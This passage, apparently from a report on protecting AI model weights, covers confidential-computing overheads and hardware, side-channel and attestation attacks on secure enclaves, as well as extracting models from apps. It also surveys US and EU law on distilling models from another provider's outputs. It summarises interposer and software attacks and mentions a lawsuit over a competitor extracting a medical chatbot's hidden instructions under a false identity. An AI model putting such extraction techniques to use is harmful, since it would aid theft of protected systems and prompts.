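| Four B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
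| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 to 7.5% | NVIDIA |

The H100 study reports 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the difference in speed by the slower, confidential speed, while the table divides it by the ordinary speed.

The GPU's own calculations run at almost full speed. Much of the slowdown comes from the many small jobs that the processor sends to the GPU for each new token. The command channel is encrypted, so each job takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, the software sent about 185 jobs per step, and the step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the jobs removes most of the delay. With several GPUs, traffic between them adds further delay, which is why training lost 10 to 13 per cent of its speed.

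Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both companies have an interest in low figures. Even so, the 34 to 39 per cent penalty comes from the same study as the 1.5 per cent one, and a hospital without specialist engineers could easily end up closer to the higher figure.

### Gemini in a client's data centre

Google sells such a product, called Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API. According to Google Cloud, the client buys a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and two Intel Xeon 8592+ processors, and gives Google its identification details. A Google technician then visits to install the software. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, and prompts stay on the client's local network.

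The server must also stay connected to Google over the internet for attestation. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This lets Google keep checking the machine after installation, but a network fault could cut a hospital off from its local model.

Google Cloud lists one supported model for clients' own data centres, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it was already offering for them in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A thief who broke the protection would therefore get an old model. Giving clients only older or smaller models is a sensible precaution, because the provider cannot take the weights back if the hardware fails to protect them.

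### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Researchers have broken the protection on the generation of Intel processor used in Google's certified server. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that places a small circuit board, or *interposer*, between a memory module and its slot. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The processor's memory encryption turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text every time. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an attacker watching the memory traffic can therefore build a dictionary that matches scrambled values to real ones.

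The team used this to extract attestation keys from machines that still counted as fully trusted. For a model's owner, that is worse than losing a few pieces of memory, because someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the provider's server may then release the key that decrypts the entire weight file. The team also ran GPU work outside the protected area while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

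The attacker also needs control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time required at three minutes. A burglar in a cloud company's data centre would struggle to meet both conditions, but a hospital that owns the server already meets them. Google's record of each server's identity might make a forged machine easier to spot, but would not prevent tampering with a registered one.

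Other interposers are cheaper or more capable. In 2025, the Belgian university KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which cost less than 50 euros but worked on the older DDR4 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small board for current DDR5 memory that makes selected writes disappear, so the processor reads the old contents as though they were new. The encryption doesn't reveal this because old data still decrypts correctly, and these systems don't check that data is current. On Intel's TDX, the team used dropped writes to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The board runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install, but The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must also control the server.

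The chip makers do not dispute that such attacks work. Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix, and NVIDIA says its design does not cover physical attacks. This position is reasonable for a cloud data centre with guards and cameras, but it gives little assurance to a provider whose model runs in a building the client owns.

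### Attacks through software and side channels

Some attacks need no physical access, so they also matter to a client that rents a cloud server. *Mior* (2026) breaks AMD's SEV-SNP using only software. When an AMD server starts, a security processor fills in a table recording which virtual machine owns each part of memory. *Mior* redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the startup checks pass but the real table is never set up. The host can then read or change the protected machine's memory, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data from traces that protected machines leave in an AMD processor's cache.

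A *side channel* reveals information indirectly, through timing, power use or patterns of memory access. *TDXRay* (2026) showed that a malicious cloud operator can trace which parts of memory a machine protected by Intel's TDX is using. Its researchers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. AMD responded that such techniques are already known and that SEV-SNP, its counterpart to TDX, does not promise to prevent them. It advises developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. Access patterns probably reveal more about prompts than about weights, because most models read the same weights in the same order whatever their values.

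Electromagnetic emissions may be a greater danger to the weights themselves. *Kraken* (2026) describes extracting weights from the signals a GPU gives off as it calculates, and includes an attack on language models from further away. Encrypting memory does not remove these signals, because the GPU has to calculate with the decrypted weights.

Genuine attestation can also mislead, because it proves what software a machine is running but not where the machine is or whether the client's connection ends there. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checked a legitimate server but sent encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

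The model's owner still has to trust the chip makers. If Intel, AMD or NVIDIA built in a secret way to read protected memory, or lost control of its signing keys, the verification checks would still pass. Moving verification from Google to Intel reduces the owner's dependence on Google, but the owner then has to trust Intel both to make the chip and to verify it.

### Shielding only part of a model

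Phones and older GPUs often lack a protected area large or fast enough for a whole model. *No Privacy Left Outside*, a 2024 study by Ziqi Zhang and colleagues, notes that running an entire network inside a protected area can make it up to 50 times slower. Developers have therefore put only the layers they consider sensitive there.

Shielding only some layers fails when the developer started from a public model, as most small developers do. Suppose a company tunes a 32-layer open model and shields eight layers. An attacker can copy the other 24, which already contain much of what the tuning changed, and take the missing eight from the public model. Some training on the company model's answers can then repair the mismatch. Zhang's group tried this kind of attack on existing methods of choosing which layers to shield and found them less safe than people had believed. In the *Gecko* experiment,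 a copying attack was likewise much more accurate when the attacker had the exposed part of the model.

Zhang's group proposed deciding what to protect before training. The developer leaves the public model unchanged, trains small private additions to it and shields only those, so the exposed part is something an attacker could already download. The group reports the same protection as shielding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier methods that shield only part of it. The approach suits a hospital that has tuned an open model, but not a provider whose entire model is secret.

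### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. In a toy version, the secret key is 7 and encrypting a number means multiplying it by 7, so 2 and 3 become 14 and 21. A computer that doesn't know the key can add 14 and 21 to get 35, and the key's owner divides by 7 to get 5. Real schemes are far harder to break, but they make each operation vastly slower, and steps other than addition and multiplication need workarounds that take even more computation.

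Normally the client encrypts its prompt and the provider runs the model, so the weights never leave the provider's servers and the provider never reads the prompt. Secure multi-party computation, which *VeilTune* used for training, can split both the weights and the prompt into random-looking shares that no single computer can interpret. The computers then have to exchange large amounts of data at nearly every layer.

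In 2023, a multi-party system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. *Cachemir* (2026), which uses homomorphic encryption, reports under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU. At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token letter would take almost 14 hours. Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, took 8.28 milliseconds per token in Asad and Grunseid's slow, untuned confidential setup, so the same letter would take about four seconds.

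Cryptographic methods are therefore practical for short classifications and small models, but not yet for writing letters with a large model. Faster designs often let one side see intermediate values, which can reveal the weights, as the attack on shuffled values showed.

### Models inside apps

Many app developers have not tried to hide their models. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41 per cent left their models unprotected, so anyone could take the files from the app package. The researchers also extracted models from 66 per cent of the protected apps they tested, using fairly simple tools. The study predates language models on phones, and developers may have become more careful since.

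Encrypting the weights file stops someone who only unpacks the app. But the app must decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone who controls the phone can then copy them from memory. *Obfuscation*, which disguises the file format and the code that loads it, makes the weights slower to find but still leaves them in memory. Storing the decryption key in the phone's security chip prevents someone from reading the key out of the app, but the decrypted weights still need protection while the model runs.

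A licence can forbid extraction, as Apple's does for its on-device model, but it does not make extraction harder. A developer is safest assuming that a determined customer will get the weights, and keeping anything more valuable on a server.

### The answers remain available

A client can train its own model on the answers even if the weights are perfectly protected. Protecting the weights may also make this copying harder to detect. In the setup that NVIDIA's *Introduction* recommends for clients' data centres, the provider sees neither inputs nor outputs, so it cannot look for the prompt patterns that Anthropic and OpenAI used to identify distillers.

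A single server could also produce answers quickly. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, eight B200s running MiniMax-M2.7 confidentially generated 5,717 tokens per second, or about 494 million per day. At that rate, a client could collect 4.3 billion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1, in about nine days. A provider could have the protected software count or cap tokens, but a hospital that generates thousands of letters a day would need a high cap, and someone willing to copy the model slowly could stay below it.

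## What does the law say about training on another company's outputs?

A provider that can prove a rival trained on its answers still needs a law that forbids doing so. In the United States, its best claims concern how the rival got the answers, for example by breaking a contract or using a false name. Claims to own the answers are much weaker. No provider appears to have sued anyone over distillation by early December 2026, so the closest precedents come from older disputes over, for example, insurance quotes and statistical software.

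### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid clients to use its models or their answers to produce training material for "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's models or services. The ban covers writing training tasks, scoring another model's attempts and choosing which examples to keep, so a client that uses the large model only to grade such a substitute also breaks the rule. It also covers companies that prepare data for others, and answers that a client collected for evaluation and later used for training. Clients may still use the models for research, benchmarking and building products.

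OpenAI's older rules had a clearer exception for small models. Its *Business terms* (2023) banned training models that "compete" with its products, but let clients train classifiers as long as they didn't distribute them. A hospital could therefore have trained a small model to sort its own letters by urgency. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses also refers to competing models and allows for a "Permitted Exception".

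The choice between "compete" and "substitute" matters to a hospital that wants to train its small model on the large model's answers to hard cases. The hospital doesn't sell models, so it hardly competes with OpenAI. But if the small model then handles cases the hospital used to send to OpenAI, it is a substitute in the everyday sense. The hospital would be wise to get written permission before training.

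Anthropic's terms vary by product. Its consumer terms forbid developing competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI model, which leaves some doubt about whether they cover models that don't compete. Its *K12 terms*, for schools, mention only competing models and allow exceptions that the company approves. The usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 seems to be the broadest. According to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a summary by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, the policy forbids clients to train any other AI model on outputs without permission.

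### Whom the contracts bind

To win damages for breach of contract, a provider must show that the copier agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. A copier that bought access through a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. A company that downloads published transcripts, or buys them as Anthropic says SenseTime did, has not agreed to them either. The seller may have broken its own contract. But Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer the owner of the outputs, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms*, so the buyer can say it bought them from their owner. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, counts a genuine customer who sells records of their own use as having authorised access.

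OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get its approval before they offer direct access to its models. That gives it a claim against a reseller that accepted the terms but sold access without approval, though resellers with false identities are hard to find and quick to reappear. OpenAI could also sue the copier for inducing the reseller to break its contract, if it can show that the copier knew about the terms.

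The provider would also find it hard to prove a loss. The copier usually paid for the answers, so the provider would have to claim for customers it lost to the new model, and nobody knows how much the answers improved that model.

Federal copyright law can also defeat a contract claim. In 2022, an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that it couldn't use a contract to control copying. A provider that doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers is in a similar position. But in 1996, an appeals court in Chicago upheld a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which nobody could copyright, so the result may depend on where the provider sues.

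The dispute between SAS and World Programming shows that a contract claim can succeed in one country and fail in another. World Programming, a British company, bought a cheap edition of SAS's statistical software, studied how it behaved and wrote a program that did the same job. In 2012 the European Union's highest court ruled that copyright does not protect what a program does, and that a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing how it works. An American jury nevertheless found that World Programming had broken the licence and committed fraud by pretending it would keep to it. The American court tripled the damages and ordered the company to pay about $79 million. In 2018 an English court refused to enforce the judgment.

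A provider that sued a Chinese company could expect the same trouble collecting any money it was awarded, unless the company had property or customers in the United States. European clients can't be sure that the 2012 ruling protects them, because it concerned people who had a copy of the program, and an API client doesn't have one.

### Copyright in answers and weights

For a copyright claim, the provider would have to own a copyright and show that the copier reproduced the protected expression. American law protects only works with a human author. An appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Karim (2026) concludes in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that training on answers that nobody can copyright does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine.

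*Thaler* concerned a picture that the applicant said a machine had made alone, so it doesn't settle the copyright status of text to which a person contributed a great deal. That gap won't help the provider much, because any human expression in an answer usually comes from the client who wrote the prompt, and a provider whose terms give the client the outputs has given up whatever rights it had.

Karim adds that distillation copies behaviour more than text. Copyright does not cover methods of operation, and in *Lotus v. Borland* an appeals court refused to protect a spreadsheet program's menu commands for that reason. This argument is not decisive, because whoever trains the copy still stores the answers word for word during training.

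In the nearest case about AI training, a federal judge ruled in February 2025 that Ross Intelligence, a legal-search start-up, had infringed copyright by training on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. Ross appealed. Editors at Westlaw, an established rival of Ross, had written the summaries. If a language model had written them instead, Westlaw's owner would have had far more trouble proving that it owned them.

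It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Engineers choose the data and write the training code, but an algorithm sets the weights' values, which raises the question of whether they have a human author. The answer matters little for distillation, because the student model has its own weights and doesn't copy the teacher's.

European copyright law also protects only work that reflects an author's creative choices. A separate EU right protects investment in databases, but the EU's highest court has limited it to investment in collecting existing material rather than creating new material. Generally, only people and companies based in the EU can hold this right, so an American provider would gain little from it.

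### Trade secrets

American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It prohibits acquiring such information by improper means, which under the federal statute include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A model's weights clearly qualify as a trade secret, but a distiller gets only the model's answers, which the provider sells to the public.

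*Compulife v. Newman* is the best precedent for a provider. Compulife kept a secret database of life-insurance prices and let anyone look up individual quotes for free on a website. A hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. The trial judge found no theft of a secret because every quote was public, but an appeals court in Atlanta disagreed in 2020. It held that taking enough public quotes could amount to taking a protected part of the database, and that it might be improper to use a bot to collect more quotes than any person could. In 2024 the court upheld a finding against the competitor.

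A distiller also collects millions of individually harmless answers. But Compulife's quotes were already stored in a database, so the court could ask how much of it the hacker had taken. A model composes each answer on request, so there is no fixed collection against which to measure what a distiller took. A provider would have to argue that the secret is the model's ability, and that a student model's imitation of that ability counts as acquiring the secret. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

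The provider has a better trade-secret case when the reasoning is hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold it from every client, encrypt it and train their models not to reveal it, which helps show that they took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that tricks the model into repeating it can't easily claim that it was only studying a product on public sale.

The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets lets people study and test a product they lawfully have, unless a valid duty restricts them. It also treats conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices" as unlawful. A provider's terms and a copier's use of fake accounts could therefore both count against the copier.

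### False accounts and computer-misuse law

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids using a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a client with legitimate access that uses the answers it receives to train a model its contract forbids breaks the contract but probably commits no computer crime.

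Using stolen API keys is the clearest violation. Using accounts under invented names is a less clear case. An appeals court in California ruled in 2016 that breaking a website's terms is not enough for a violation, but that Power Ventures had violated the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop. A provider therefore has a stronger case when a company it has banned returns under new names, provided it can show that the same company was behind both sets of accounts. To sue, the provider also needs at least $5,000 of qualifying losses in a year, which the cost of investigating thousands of accounts should easily exceed.

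Just Security considers this law a more direct fit than trade-secret law, but notes that charges against people in China would be hard to enforce. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that payments for them could count as money laundering. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors would have to show that the deception was aimed at money or property, and a copier that paid full price would dispute that.

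Two lawsuits involve related conduct, but neither concerns training on a model's outputs. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The service's customers used the models to make sexual deepfakes. CNAS reports that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued a competitor, alleging that it had used a doctor's identity to gain access to the chatbot and extract its hidden instructions. A distillation case would probably also involve access by deception.

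### Licences for open models

A developer that wants to avoid these disputes can train on an open model's outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allows distillation. Other licences attach conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using its outputs to improve other language models. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, but a developer that distributes the resulting model must begin that model's name with "Llama". Google's licence for its early Gemma models treated a model distilled from Gemma's outputs as a derivative, subject to the same restrictions on use.

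The copyright status of weights matters more here. If copyright protects them, anyone who copies the file without a licence infringes. If it doesn't, the licence conditions are only a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may not be bound by it.

Free terms can also change. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A client should therefore check the licence of the exact version it uses. Clients that reach models through OpenRouter can get some help from a setting that, according to CNAS, selects only models whose developers permit distillation.

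### Government action

The White House has described distillation campaigns as a national-security threat, and Congress is considering bills, but by the latest reports no new law or sanction was in force. This was the position in late 2026:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Promises help for American companies and consequences for foreign copiers | Issued 23 April |
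| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Would have the government identify and punish foreign copiers | Passed a House committee unanimously on 22 April; pending in mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would have a federal agency write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks | Announced in October |
| Entity List, an export blacklist | Would require licences for exports to the companies listed | No listings over distillation by mid-October |
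| Emergency sanctions order | Could ban American companies from serving copiers, or freeze copiers' assets | Proposed by outside experts |

In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress on 15 November to pass H.R. 8283. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the White House memorandum describes existing computer-misuse and trade-secret laws as inadequate against large-scale extraction.

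Zhou (2026) reported in October, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", so they could act on evidence too weak for a court. But CNAS explains that export rules don't currently treat API access to a model as an export, so a listing might not stop an American company from answering a copier's requests. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu was still extracting material from Claude in the summer of 2026.

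CNAS and Just Security both propose an emergency order to close that gap, with penalties that grow if the copying continues. Just Security would start with the Entity List, move on to bans on computing services and sanctions on individuals, and only then freeze the companies' assets. It warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. A court might also have to decide whether a model's answers fall under the emergency law's exemption for "informational materials", which helped TikTok block restrictions in 2020.

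CNAS says that providers hesitate to share signs of distillation with each other because they are unsure what antitrust and communications-privacy laws allow, and it asks the government for guidance.

### Is it fair to forbid it?

Providers spend billions of dollars on training and recover the money by selling access. Just Security argues that a rival that extracts the same abilities and gives them away undermines that business. But American copyright law doesn't protect investment for its own sake. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory, however much work had gone into them. Providers can reply that contracts exist partly to cover what copyright leaves out, but a contract binds only those who agree to it.

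OpenAI also gives safety as a reason for the ban, since a model trained on its outputs can gain abilities without the safeguards. Experiments with student models support that concern, but the ban addresses it poorly. It forbids a well-tested rival and, unless some other rule applies, permits a carelessly built model that doesn't replace an OpenAI product. OpenAI could answer that the most dangerous copies are the ones capable enough to be substitutes. Even so, a rule mainly about safety would depend on how the new model was tested.

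The best-known objection to the providers' complaints is that they did the same to others. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that American companies built their models largely from other people's work, and that lawsuits accuse them of taking it without consent or payment. Before Anthropic settled a lawsuit brought by book authors, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Both sides can use that ruling. If a model may learn from a book without its author's permission, it is hard to see why learning from a chatbot's answer is theft. Providers can reply that the distillers lied to get access they had been refused, which is different from reading published work. This is a good reply to a company with thousands of false accounts, although downloading pirated books was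 improper access too. It doesn't apply to a client that paid under its own name.

Critics also say that the bans protect the leading companies from competition. American courts have sometimes been wary of such terms. In 1990 an appeals court refused to enforce a program's copyright because the owner's standard licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years, though it still held the defendants liable for fraud. A provider can point out that clients may learn from open models instead, so no single ban keeps a newcomer out. That argument is weaker for tasks where the best closed models are well ahead, particularly if all their owners use similar terms.

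Nobody in the dispute wants to ban all distillation. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" (Fortune, 2026). CNAS notes that OpenAI sells tools for it and that the Allen Institute for AI used it to build Olmo 3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, distinguishes making smaller, more efficient models from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation".

Lawmakers have not yet turned that distinction into a workable definition. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that the AI Cyber Defense Act would leave the task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to 何, critics of H.R. 8283 object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. They also say the government could put a company on its public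 list of offenders based on an AI company's accusation, without independent evidence. They would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protect open-source work and safety research. Such a law would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, but a hospital that trained a model on its AI provider's answers would face at most a breach-of-contract claim.
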